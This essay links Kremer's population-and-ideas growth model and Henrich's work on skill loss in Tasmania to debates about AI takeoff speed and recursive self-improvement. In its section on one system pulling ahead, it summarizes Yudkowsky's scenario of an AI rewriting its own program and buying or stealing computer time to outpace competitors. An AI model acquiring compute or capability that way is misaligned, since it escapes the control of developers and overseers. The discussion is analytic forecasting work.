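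The regions' technology levels followed the order of their land areas. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farms, cities and elaborate calendars. Next came mainland Australians, who were foragers, and then Tasmanians, who also foraged but lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles. Everyone on Flinders Island had died. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the four inhabited regions would fall in order of land area only 1 time in 24, or 1 time in 120 with Flinders Island included.

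Kremer also tried to predict the densities. Dividing the hyperbola with B = 1 by land area gives

1/d = 1/d₀ − aTt

where d is people per square kilometre, d₀ is the density at the start, T is the region's area, t is the time since separation and a is the slope that links population to its growth rate. He started every region at 0.031 people per square kilometre, the world average for 10,000 BC, and chose a so that the Old World came out right. The last column of the table repeats his method with growth proportional to the square root of population (λ = 0.5, φ = 1, so B = 0.5). The Flinders predictions are also new calculations.

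| Region | Area (million km²) | People in 1500 (millions) | Estimated density | Predicted, B = 1 | Predicted, B = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 | 0.22 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 | 0.059 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 | 0.032 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

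The model predicts the order of the regions' population densities better than the densities themselves. It is fitted to the Old World's density, and its predictions for the three smallest lands barely differ from their starting densities, so only the Americas are a demanding test. Their estimated density is more than six times the prediction. Kremer notes that his population figure for the Americas is at the low end of published estimates, so the true gap may be larger. He also had to use a slope of 3.35 percentage points of growth per billion people, about six times the slope in his regression on world population.

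He suggests several ways to improve the fit. The prediction for the Americas rises to about 0.2 if ten million people were alive in 10,000 BC and sub-Saharan Africa counts as a separate region. Farming in the Americas may also have been a cluster of inventions, each making the next easier. The economist David Romer pointed out to him that φ above 1 and λ below 1 would match the Americas, although those values conflict with modern data. A weaker effect of population improves the prediction for the Americas, as the last column shows, but the predicted population of Australia is then more than twice the actual one.

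The regions differed in more than size. Over half of Australia is desert, and Athenarium, a blog that draws on Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, points out that Australia had no major crops or animals that people could domesticate. A larger landmass usually has more wild species and climates, so its people have a better chance of finding something worth farming, however many inventors they have. This explanation predicts the same ranking as Kremer's. The 1-in-24 figure is evidence against pure chance, but neither it nor the five cases can show which explanation is right.

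He adds Britain and Japan as looser examples, but they have a similar problem. Britain fell behind Europe after the sea cut it off around 5500 BC, and immigrants brought farming around 4000 BC. But farming was still spreading across Europe at the time, and Britain is at the far end.

Flinders Island provides little evidence about invention. Its last inhabitants died about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off, which Kremer takes as a possible sign that they had lost technology. The island covers about 680 square kilometres, so at his starting density it would have held 21 people. Even a population ten times as large could have died out through a run of bad luck in births and deaths. *Life on the edge*, a study of foragers on Malta, lists such instability among the main risks for small, isolated island groups.

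Tasmania and mainland Australia are the most useful pair to compare because neither had farming, so a lack of crops can't explain the difference in their technology. The hyperbolic model can't explain it either. It predicts population densities that differ by only 10%, which at a land share of one third means mainland technology should have been about 3% better, but the actual toolkits differed by far more.

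### What the Tasmanians lacked

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, compares the tools of Tasmanians with those of Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north. People walked to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, and the sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the roughly 4,000 Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. The Australians to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, sewn bark canoes and several kinds of fishing spear.

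Tasmanians once made bone tools but gradually stopped. The Rocky Cape site has three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago, fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago, and no bone tools after about 3,500 years ago. Some of the bone tools were probably used to make warm clothing. The Tasmanians whom Europeans met wore a wallaby skin over their shoulders and smeared themselves with grease.

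Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites at about the same time. Fish had supplied perhaps a fifth of the Tasmanians' meat, but by the time Europeans came, the idea of eating it disgusted them. One archaeologist suspects that the old fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Their stone tools improved slightly over the same period.

Mainland Australians had hundreds of tools and Tasmanians had two dozen, yet the mainlanders lived no more densely. The mainland's deserts may explain this. But many of the extra tools may instead have made life easier without feeding many more people, in which case having more tools need not have much effect on population growth.

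### How a small group loses a hard skill

Henrich's explanation is the copying model that later researchers used to simulate early modern behaviour. With N learners, a usual copying loss of α and a spread of β between copies, the change in skill per generation is

β(ln N + 0.577) − α

The logarithm appears because Henrich assumes the copies follow a lopsided bell curve, with exceptional copies quickly becoming rarer. Doubling the group raises the best copy by only 0.69β, whether the group grows from 10 to 20 or from 10,000 to 20,000.

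A hard skill with α = 8 and β = 1, in arbitrary units of skill, improves by about 0.9 per generation in a group of 4,000 learners. If rising seas cut the group to 1,000, below the critical size of 1,674 for this skill, the skill declines by about 0.5 per generation. An easier skill with α = 5 improves by 3.9 per generation in the larger group and by 2.5 in the smaller one, so isolation only slows its progress. This matches an archaeological record in which bone tools vanished while stone tools improved.

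As a hard skill declines, people eventually give it up for one that is easier to copy, such as making a one-piece spear instead of a barbed one.

For Tasmania, Henrich puts N at 800 to 1,000. He starts from 4,000 people, assumes that men and women learned different skills, and leaves out children and, for the lower figure, old people. He also assumes that people all over the island learned from one another, since European practices spread there quickly. The model can explain why some skills disappeared, but nobody has measured α and β for a boomerang or a bone needle, so nobody could have used it to predict which skills would disappear.

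### Did the Tasmanians really fall back?

Several archaeologists have argued that Tasmanians gave up some tools and practices because they were no longer worth the effort. Grease may protect better than clothing in cold, wet weather, and people with plenty of seals and seabirds may not need fish.

Henrich replies by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America. Tierra del Fuego is colder, and its foragers also lived on seals, birds and shellfish, yet they fished, sewed clothes and made bone-tipped arrows in fourteen steps with seven tools. This makes it hard to blame the climate for the Tasmanians' simpler technology. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had regular contact with larger groups to the north.

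He also cites the Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia who had little contact with the mainland. They tie with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting tools among 23 groups of foragers. This evidence is weaker, because tropical foragers generally have simpler tools than those in temperate places.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute the decline itself. They say that bone points are the only thing Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the broken end on something rough. Long after the points had gone, Tasmanians were weaving baskets, building bark canoes and waterproof shelters, and mining ochre. If these skills were harder than making bone points, their survival contradicts the copying model, which predicts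 that harder skills are lost before easier ones.

This objection is a good one against the claim of a general decline, but it weakens the feedback account less, because that account only requires that mainlanders pulled ahead. Tasmanians may never have had boomerangs or most kinds of net, and mainlanders may have invented or learned of them after the seas rose. Henrich admits that he often can't tell what the Tasmanians lost from what they never developed. Invention also didn't stop on the island, since by Kremer's account Tasmanians probably invented a crude boat about 4,000 years ago.

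### Who copies whom

The model's main assumption is that learners find the best person and copy them. Vaesen and colleagues cite field studies in which children in small societies learn mostly from their parents. In their simulations, population size has no effect on skill if people copy only their parents or copy the majority. If people copy someone at random, population size matters only within a certain range. Vaesen and colleagues add that a group can make up for having fewer gifted people by practising more. They also say that a group whose nets get worse might trade for fish or eat something else rather than abandon nets.

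Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that the 2004 paper already covered learning from parents. If people copy the most skilled person some of the time and their parents otherwise, skill changes more slowly, but the critical group size stays the same. Group size stops mattering only if nobody ever copies a more skilled person who isn't their parent.

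They also give evidence that foragers do copy such people. Among the Aka of central Africa, most people say they learned from a parent, but boys learn to hunt elephants from great elephant hunters, and the Aka recently took up the crossbow, which no parent could have passed down. A study of food taboos in the Congo Basin found that adults no longer shared their parents' taboos, whatever they said about where they had learned them. The reply is convincing on this point. Children seem to learn the basics at home and then improve by watching someone better, and the model works with only a small amount of such copying.

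The shape of the curve matters less than one might expect. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Vaesen (2012) replaced the lopsided curve with an ordinary bell curve, which produces fewer brilliant copies, and found that shrinking populations still lost skill, though less readily. Henrich and colleagues cite a study in which the skills of women learning a weaving technique in Tonga followed the lopsided curve. The study is also one of the few to estimate α and β from real learners, and its estimates suggested that a technique could easily decline when the teachers were not good enough.

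*Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2019) raises another objection, that the model works as claimed only if the best people are implausibly skilled. It proposes that people make tools with more parts because such tools work better, and that they make the extra effort where food is uncertain.

### Toolkits on islands, on farms and among foragers

If population size matters, larger societies should have more tools and more complicated ones. Islands are a good test because the sea limits contact. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific societies around the time Europeans arrived. They counted the kinds of tool and the working parts in each. A stick for prying shellfish off a reef has one part, while a baited crab trap can have sixteen. Smaller populations had simpler tools. However, ten societies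 is a small sample, and the largest population, Hawaii, had 275,000 people, far more than any forager band could have learned from. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* disputes the result and argues that neither the Tasmanian nor the Pacific data support the model.

A larger comparison, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, covers 40 groups that grew crops or kept animals. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the total number of parts. The risk of running out of food explained no additional variation.

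Among foragers the pattern reverses. *Tool use as adaptation* describes a study of North American foragers at the time of early European contact, in which people in riskier environments had richer toolkits. The reasoning is that a hunter with one chance at a seal needs a reliable harpoon, while someone with plenty of nuts and rabbits can manage with simpler tools. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that several surveys of foragers agree. It quotes Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016), who concluded in *The empirical case against the “demographic turn” in Palaeolithic archaeology* that more than two thirds of the tests carried out by then did not support the population hypothesis.

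Vaesen and colleagues counted only the eight studies that tested population against at least one rival explanation. Two found an effect of population, the Pacific study and one of food producers. Four found that only environmental risk mattered, one found that both risk and mobility did, and the last favoured a change in ecological and demographic conditions over population size. They also question the simulation that linked population density to the spread of modern behaviour. Newer genetic estimates indicate that this behaviour spread in Africa while the population there was shrinking, between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, and in Europe when the population was at its lowest.

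This is awkward for the feedback account because the clearest evidence that larger populations improve technology comes from people who farmed, while everyone alive during the long delay was a forager.

### Headcount and contact

Henrich and colleagues answer that the forager studies measured the wrong population. The model depends on how many people learn from one another, which a census of a single community doesn't measure. One of the studies treated nine Shoshone groups and four Paiute groups as separate cases, although Shoshone groups married each other, raided together and met every year for rituals. The Yurok, Karok and Hupa of California, also counted as separate cases, used the same shell money. Comparing such groups is like finding similar tools in large and small American cities and concluding that population has no effect.

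The population figures are poor. Most of the forager studies took them from one source, and when Henrich and colleagues checked fifteen Californian groups against an older survey of the evidence, only one figure matched. For one group of Yokuts, the source gives 360 people and the survey gives 3,900. Errors that large would hide a real effect. Henrich and colleagues also object to the count of eight studies, saying that it includes three with the same or very similar data and one that contains no test, and omits eight others that support their view.

 

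If the reply is right, it helps Kremer, who treated the whole world as one pool of inventors. But it also makes the hypothesis harder to test. If headcounts alone can't count against it, researchers have to measure contact independently, or any failed test can be blamed on hidden connections. Islands avoid this problem, which is a reason to give the Pacific study more weight than its ten cases would otherwise deserve.

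Contact between people may not rise in proportion to population density. *Stabilization of cultural innovations depends on population density*, a study of rock art, assumes that a forager's encounters with others rise with the square root of density, because people travel further where the population is sparser. It describes the evidence for this as relatively weak. If the assumption holds, quadrupling population density would only double each forager's encounters.

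The two sides also disagree about specialists. Vaesen and colleagues point out that large societies can have full-time blacksmiths and carpenters, which might explain their better tools without lucky copies. More people would still lead to better technology, so this hardly matters for the feedback account. But foragers had few specialists, so a link that works through specialists would have been weak for most of human history, which is relevant to the delay.

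### Groups in the laboratory

Experiments avoid the problem of contact because the researcher decides who can learn from whom. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) review the main experiments and add their own in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*.

Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Players saw how to make a simple arrowhead, which earned little, and a complicated fishing net, which earned more but was easier to get wrong. Larger groups made better tools. Small groups were much more likely to fall back on arrowheads and lose the ability to make the net.

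Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) passed image-editing and knot-tying skills down a chain of "generations", with each learner seeing the work of either one or five people from the generation before. Learners who saw the work of five people maintained more skill. In Henrich's equation, going from one person to five has the same effect as going from 1,000 learners to 5,000, so these small groups are a fairer test of the equation than their size suggests.

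Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen (2010) found no such effect. Their participants built paper planes after looking at the planes of one, two or three predecessors, and seeing more planes did not make the new ones fly further. But everyone had the same total time to look, so those with three planes had less time for each.

Fay and colleagues repeated the task with 543 students and gave everyone the same time per plane. Over eight generations, flight distance rose by 1.21 metres in chains with one plane to copy and by 0.22 metres with two, but fell by 0.23 metres with four. It rose by 1.38 metres for people who built eight planes on their own. The larger groups had better planes to copy from the start, and learners tended to copy the ones that flew well, but they copied less accurately as the number of planes increased. The researchers suspect that four designs were too many to hold in mind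 at once.

The results differ mainly because people in the fishing-net and knot experiments saw scores and could study only the best example, while people in the plane experiments had to look at everything. A young forager is probably closer to the first situation, since everyone in a camp knows who the good hunters are and the forager has years to watch them. If so, a larger group helps only if people throughout it can learn who the best hunters are.

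### Forgetting less or inventing more

*Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* separates two effects that most of these studies combine. A larger group has more people to invent things, and it also has more people who know each existing tool, so it is less likely to lose one. The feedback loop in Kremer's equations depends entirely on larger groups inventing more, but much of the evidence is about their losing less. *Complexity and technological evolution* makes this criticism of the fishing-net experiment, in which players had to retain a complex technology that the researchers had shown them rather than invent a more complex one.

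Henrich and colleagues do cite some evidence about new ideas. A study of Polynesian languages found that larger populations gained new words faster and smaller ones lost old words faster, and other work shows that larger cities produce more patents. But inventing a word takes little effort, and inventive people move to cities, so neither result is much evidence of how quickly a larger population of foragers would have improved its spears.

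The delay depends on how much faster a larger population improves its technology, which none of the studies measures. In Kremer's model, technology improves four times as fast when the population grows from one million foragers to four million. In Henrich's model, the same growth makes the hard skill from the earlier example improve only 22% faster if all the foragers learn from one another. If they instead live in separate networks that grow from 2,000 people to 8,000, the skill improves almost nine times as fast, because 2,000 is barely above the critical size. Foragers in networks below the critical size would have been losing the skill until their numbers rose.

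## What the delay says about the value of intelligence

Human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains, but humans have achieved far more. One argument about artificial intelligence is that a machine that surpassed people by a similar margin might gain a similar advantage over them. The long delay before human dominance is relevant to this argument if small populations and a small stock of ideas held foragers back.

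### Small differences in brains

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a detailed version of the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees', but he thinks most of the difference in ability comes from how the brain works. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging an ancestral brain had been enough, people would probably have appeared much sooner.

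He also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work with less energy. If further thinking brought no benefit, natural selection would favour a smaller brain. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so he concludes that the benefits of extra thinking must have outweighed the energy it used. Later improvements also don't seem to have taken vastly longer than earlier ones. He expects an AI that can improve its own program to advance faster still, because people have never been able to use their discoveries to build themselves better brains.

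The long delay before human dominance is an obvious objection to the idea that intelligence alone gives a species power. If it did, humans should have become dominant much sooner. Early *Homo sapiens* had brains about as large as ours but lived by foraging for 290,000 years. A visitor in 100,000 BCE would have seen a clever animal with good tools and little sign that it would ever reach the Moon.

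On the feedback account, human brains were good enough to start the loop between population and ideas, but the loop ran slowly because there were few people and few ideas to build on. Roodman's equation with losses also suggests how a small difference in ability could lead to a huge difference in outcome. Suppose one species loses knowledge when its population is below 15,000. If B = 1, a change in the brain that doubles inventiveness, s, halves that threshold to 7,500. A population of 10,000 would then accumulate techniques very slowly instead of losing them. Given enough time, the gap between two species that differ only twofold in inventiveness can grow without limit.

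More accurate copying would have a similar effect. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a post about how suddenly AI might improve, points out that if the chance of copying a skill correctly rises from 90% to 95%, the skill can be expected to pass through twice as many people before someone gets it wrong.

The human lead over chimpanzees is therefore a poor measure of how much more able an individual human is. It shows that a modest gain in ability can have enormous consequences, but they may take hundreds of thousands of years to appear.

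### Counting lives instead of years

In Kremer's simple model, technology grows at a rate of g·p, so each year of a person's life adds the same percentage to it. A thousand people contribute as much in one year as one person would in a thousand years. The delay should therefore look shorter when measured in human lives.

The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that 117 billion people were born between 190,000 BCE and 2022. The shares below are calculated from its figures.

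| Period | Births (billions) | Share of births | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190,000–8000 BCE | 9.0 | 8% | 95% |
| 8000 BCE–1 CE | 46.0 | 39% | 4% |
| 1–1750 | 42.5 | 36% | 0.9% |
| 1750–2022 | 19.5 | 17% | 0.1% |

On these figures, more than twice as many people have been born since 1750 as were born before 8000 BCE. Few of the people who have ever lived were foragers, so it is less surprising that foragers made so few of humanity's inventions, even though their era covers most of human history.

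But the figure of nine billion is probably much too low. The Bureau starts with two people, for simplicity, and one of its entries contradicts the rest of the table. The table shows the population rising from two million in 50,000 BCE to five million in 8000 BCE, with 80 births a year per thousand people. At that rate, even a population that stayed at two million would have had 6.7 billion children over that period, but the table lists only 1.1 billion births.

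Kremer's population figures give a very different count. If population grew at a steady rate from one million in 300,000 BC to four million in 10,000 BC, it averaged about 2.2 million. At the Bureau's birth rate, that makes about 50 billion births before farming, or roughly a third of the total. The Bureau's birth rate is doubtful too. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* argues that the Bureau assumes a pre-industrial life expectancy far below what any documented population has had over a sustained period, and estimates 66 billion births in all. A lower birth rate would reduce the count for early farmers as well as foragers, so it would change the total more than the foragers' share.

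Foragers account for about a fifth of the population doublings up to 1750 in Kremer's table, which has two doublings before farming and about seven and a half after. They account for 9% of births up to 1750 on the Bureau's figures, or 36% with Kremer's population figures for the forager period. Depending on the estimate, each forager may on average have contributed more than twice as much to growth as each later person, or only half as much. Counting lives makes the delay much less puzzling, but it can't establish that people were equally inventive throughout.

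### The collective brain

On the feedback account, intelligence is valuable, but much of human power comes from population size and accumulated ideas. Michael Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) take this further in *Innovation in the collective brain*, comparing people in a society to neurons in a brain. They argue that an invention doesn't depend on one genius, just as a thought doesn't depend on one neuron. Inventions come from luck, from combining existing ideas and from many small improvements. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan get the credit for the light bulb, for example, but at least 22 people had invented incandescent bulbs before them. Different people have also often made the same discovery at about the same time, as with calculus and natural selection, which suggests that the necessary ideas were already in circulation.

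Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, also interpret the growth of the brain differently from Yudkowsky. They argue that the 56 billion neurons our ancestors gained over about two million years were useful mainly for learning from and teaching other people, rather than for solving problems alone. If so, Yudkowsky is right that larger brains were an advantage, but they may have helped only among people who had something worth learning. Explorers with modern brains have often failed to survive in unfamiliar places because they lacked local know-how.

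Culture can also make each person better at solving problems. Someone who has learned numbers and fractions can answer questions that an equally gifted person without them cannot. Part of what looks like individual intelligence today therefore comes from a stock of ideas that early *Homo sapiens* had not yet built up.

Henrich (2009), in *The evolution of innovation-enhancing institutions*, uses a simple model to compare the importance of contact with that of individual invention. A hypothetical example shows why contact can matter more. Suppose one person in ten can work out a useful technique, but nobody copies anyone else. Only a tenth of each generation will have the technique. Now suppose only one person in a thousand can work it out, but a group of a thousand people all learn from one another. The chance that someone in the group discovers it is 63% in the first generation and 99% within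 five. Once someone does, everyone learns it, even though each person is a hundred times less likely to work it out alone than in the first case.

Individual ability still matters in this example, because a thousand clever people who copied one another would almost certainly all have the technique within one generation. In Kremer's simple model, doubling people's inventiveness would have cut a delay of 300,000 years to 150,000. Inventiveness can therefore matter a great deal even if it never changed, as the feedback account assumes.

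Muthukrishna and Henrich accept that ability matters at the start. In their simulations, cumulative culture is more likely to begin among ancestors who are good at learning on their own, because they have knowledge worth copying. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) reports an experiment with people and computer-controlled learners in which human reasoning was also important for producing new designs, but groups made more complex objects than any isolated person could in the same time.

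### The case for individual ability

Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that large populations, language and writing explain human success. He agrees that the more we credit these causes, the less we can credit better brains. But he also considers the reply that the causes depend on one another. If engineers could transfer skills directly from one chimpanzee to another, chimpanzees would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years, because they would lack the ability to form the ideas in the first place.

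A more careful version of the objection is that people made a huge, one-time gain when they became able to accumulate knowledge at all, and that getting better at accumulating it could matter far less. Yudkowsky answers that the printing press only improved on writing but was followed by an industrial revolution. He accepts that our ancestors may have crossed important thresholds, but doubts that such a young species has already crossed all of them. People still can't, for example, copy a skill from one head to another or add brain tissue when a problem needs it.

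Yudkowsky's best-known example of individual skill against numbers is a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote with advice from five strong players. About 5,000 people voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have played alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky thinks the team would have done better if its members could have copied one another's skill directly. He acknowledges in a later note that Kasparov read the team's online discussions during the game, which makes it weaker evidence. Kasparov had also learned from generations of earlier chess players, so his skill was partly a product of the collective brain.

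Yudkowsky also thinks that adding scientists speeds up science remarkably little. There were far more scientists between 1970 and 2010 than in the previous forty years, but he sees no matching increase in the pace of change. In the general equation for ideas, this would mean a low λ, which would also weaken the feedback account of the delay. But he admits that this is an impression of fields he mostly doesn't know well, and that problems may have become harder, which would lower φ rather than λ.

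The strongest argument for the value of individual ability is that it limits which ideas a mind can have at all. More chimpanzees would not make up for the abilities that chimpanzees lack, and a sufficiently capable mind might find ideas that no number of people could. The delay is not evidence against this, because it shows only how slowly one kind of mind progressed when it started with almost nothing.

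### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano questioned the comparison with chimpanzees in another way in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length. He argued that natural selection did little to make chimpanzees good at designing technology or building up knowledge, because they don't live by either. Simple changes might therefore have made them much better at both. Selection also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know, even when the group gains a lot. AI developers aim for useful systems from the start, so they should find the easy improvements early, and progress should be smoother.

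*Continuing the takeoffs debate* asks why no other animal has developed anything like human culture if simple changes would be enough. It assigns a 45% probability to Christiano's explanation that natural selection didn't directly favour cultural skills, 40% to the possibility that these skills are of little use to animals with less general and social ability, and 15% to the possibility that they are too complex for such animals to acquire. If general ability has to come first, AI might also improve suddenly once it has the necessary foundations. Developers may miss simple improvements too. AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized an early type in *Perceptrons*.

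In an exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky objected that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but much less than 10% of humanity's impact. Whatever natural selection was favouring, a small number of genetic changes produced a brain that could eventually design a nuclear power plant, even though our ancestors had needed it only for tasks such as making handaxes and outwitting one another. He concluded that small changes to a mind's design can make it far more general, and that AI researchers might come across such a change before less general systems had transformed the economy.

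Yudkowsky's point about ability is a good one, but the delay weakens his comparison of impact. For nearly all of the time that people have had this brain, they had no power plants either. He says himself that people later needed new ways of thinking but no further change to the brain. Most of the impact therefore came hundreds of thousands of years after the change in the brain. Anyone who expects a more general AI to have its impact quickly needs a reason why AI would not face a similar delay.

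### What an AI system would inherit

Developers train language models on a large part of what people have written, so a new system starts with knowledge that took humanity 300,000 years to accumulate, rather than with a forager's stock of ideas. Each human child, by contrast, has to learn even the basics anew from other people.

Developers can also copy a trained system, with all its skills, onto as many computers as they can supply. The first *Homo sapiens* needed well over 100,000 years to double in number, whereas the number of copies of an AI system can double as soon as the available hardware does. A skill could disappear when a few foragers died, but an AI system's skills aren't lost when one copy stops running. AI development would therefore largely avoid the shortage of minds, the shortage of ideas and the loss of skills that together could explain the human delay.

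Yudkowsky also concedes that inherited knowledge and equipment matter. He says that even a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human, might take a while to build advanced tools if someone dropped it into the thirteenth century without any knowledge of physics or chemistry. He thinks a similar delay is less likely now that laboratories can make proteins to order and huge amounts of data are available.

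The human delay is therefore a poor reason to expect AI to have little effect for a long time. But inheriting human knowledge isn't enough to make progress explosive, because today's scientists have inherited it too. Earlier scientists have also already made many of the easy discoveries. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives the example of new drugs. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Some useful knowledge is also not written down, because people pass it on only by working together.

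Experiments could be another limit. Yudkowsky points out that faster-thinking astronomers would still have to wait for telescope time. But many laboratories close at night so their researchers can sleep, which suggests that in those fields people's time is scarcer than equipment. AI could speed up such research considerably before it needed new instruments.

Some writers expect AI to repeat humanity's sudden rise, with a system that starts to learn much faster than its training process can teach it. Quintin Pope rejects this analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, and the feedback account gives one reason to share his doubts. Human progress took off after people began to keep and combine what earlier generations had learned. AI developers already do this, so their systems can't get the same gain by starting later.

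### One system ahead of everyone else

The claim that a single AI system would leave all others behind is much stronger. *Foom & Doom 1* describes a scenario, associated especially with Yudkowsky, in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months, using very little computing power.

Avoiding the long delay that humans faced doesn't by itself show that one AI system could pull ahead of its competitors, because any developer with enough money can train a system on human writing and copy it. Yudkowsky describes a view, which he roughly attributes to Hanson, that a single AI would contribute little compared with a world economy of billions of people. Yudkowsky thinks a system could still pull ahead by rewriting its own program and buying or stealing computer time, since neither requires waiting for new chip factories. It could then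 use each improvement to find the next before its competitors caught up.

Secrecy alone would give an AI project a much smaller lead than isolation gave large societies over small ones. Suppose the project does 1% of the world's research, keeps its own findings secret and uses everyone else's. It can then draw on 100 units of research, while its competitors can draw on 99. To match everyone else's combined output, it would have to be about a hundred times as productive as they are for the same effort.

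The stronger claim therefore depends on a very large jump in individual ability, or on one project controlling a large share of all research. Human history offers little evidence about such a jump because, according to the feedback account, people's ability stayed roughly the same while their numbers and knowledge grew.

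## Whether AI could restart the acceleration

In Kremer's model, extra output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output further. That loop broke when birth rates fell, because growing output no longer led to more potential inventors. AI could restore the loop, since companies can spend extra output on computers, and computers have begun to do research. Economists have adapted models of long-run human growth to include AI, and in these models AI can restart the acceleration, but under different conditions from those the human population met.

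### Computers instead of children

Roodman notes that Ronald Lee's 1988 model already allowed for this break by having technology slow population growth. After birth rates fell, the number of researchers kept rising only because countries moved a growing share of their workers into research, which cannot continue forever.

Computers don't go through a demographic transition, because a company will buy another one as long as its work is worth more than it costs, however rich the company becomes. AI systems are therefore much like people in a Malthusian economy, whose numbers rise until each barely earns a living. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. The human population took about 34 years to double even when it was growing fastest.

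However, the new loop is not yet complete. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI companies fund most of their spending with money from investors, who expect large revenues later, rather than with current AI revenue.

### When software does the research

The simplest model holds the number of computers fixed and asks whether AI could accelerate by improving its own software. Ord explains how it works. If a better program does the same research with half the computing, the same machines can run twice as many artificial researchers. Write C for the amount of computing, or compute, and A for the efficiency of the software. Research labour is then C·A, and the general equation for ideas becomes

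dA/dt = g·(CA)^λ·A^φ

Dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = g·C^λ·A^(λ − (1−φ))

With compute fixed, the scale exponent is

B = λ − (1−φ)

For the human population, B was λ − (1−α)(1−φ), where 1 − α is land's share of output. Both formulas give B for the number of researchers, human or artificial, so they are comparable. The table sets λ to 1 and land's share to one third.

| φ | B for the human loop | B for the software loop |
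|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.33 | −1 |
| −2.1 | −0.03 | −2.1 |

The human feedback loop accelerates more easily than the software one because a small improvement in technology used to produce a large increase in population. With a land share of one third, technology had to improve by only 26% to double the population. Software has to become 100% more efficient to double the number of artificial researchers, and by then many of the easier improvements have already been made.

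The two conditions are easier to compare using the ratio λ/(1−φ), which is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. The human loop accelerates if this ratio is above one third, whereas the software loop needs a ratio above 1. A ratio of 0.7, for example, would have been enough to accelerate human growth since the Stone Age, but an AI system improving its own software would progress more and more slowly. The long acceleration of human history therefore does not imply that software would accelerate too.

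Falling research productivity also does not rule out a new acceleration. Thorstad argues that AI will probably not escape the rule that ideas get harder to find, and cites the computer-chip figures of Bloom and his co-authors. But chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled only about four times, a ratio of about 5, which is far above the threshold for acceleration. If chips had been doing the research on chips, with nothing else in short supply, their progress would have accelerated even though each improvement was harder to find than the last.

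The software model could overestimate growth because it assumes that AI can already do every part of AI research as well as people can. It could also underestimate growth. Ord points out that it describes growth in the amount of AI labour, not in its intelligence, and he regards it as something of a lower bound because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### When output buys more compute

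A software feedback loop too weak to accelerate progress by itself could still do so if revenue from the software paid for more computers. Suppose doubling the total amount of research yields 0.7 doublings of software efficiency. With compute fixed, progress slows. If the better software also earns enough to buy 0.4 doublings of compute, research labour rises by 1.1 doublings, and progress accelerates.

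Cunningham and colleagues work out a general rule for combining such effects. They draw each feedback loop as a chain of links and give each link an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when the quantity before it rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. The strengths of separate loops add up, and AI progress sustains its own acceleration if the total is above 1. In one loop, which requires no research on algorithms, better AI raises output, the output pays for larger training runs, and these produce better AI.

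*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors, each of which makes research in the others more productive. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. This is not a forecast, because the simulation assumes full automation of software research, but it illustrates how a little automation elsewhere can add to the feedback loop in software research.

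If machines could do all the work in the economy, including building more machines, the human formula would apply again with machines in place of people. Land's share would become the share of whatever could not be expanded, such as sites and minerals. If that share were 10%, B would be 0.69 even with the φ of −2.1 that modern American data suggest. In their review of economic models of AI, Trammell and Korinek similarly find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, whereas automating research alone might not.

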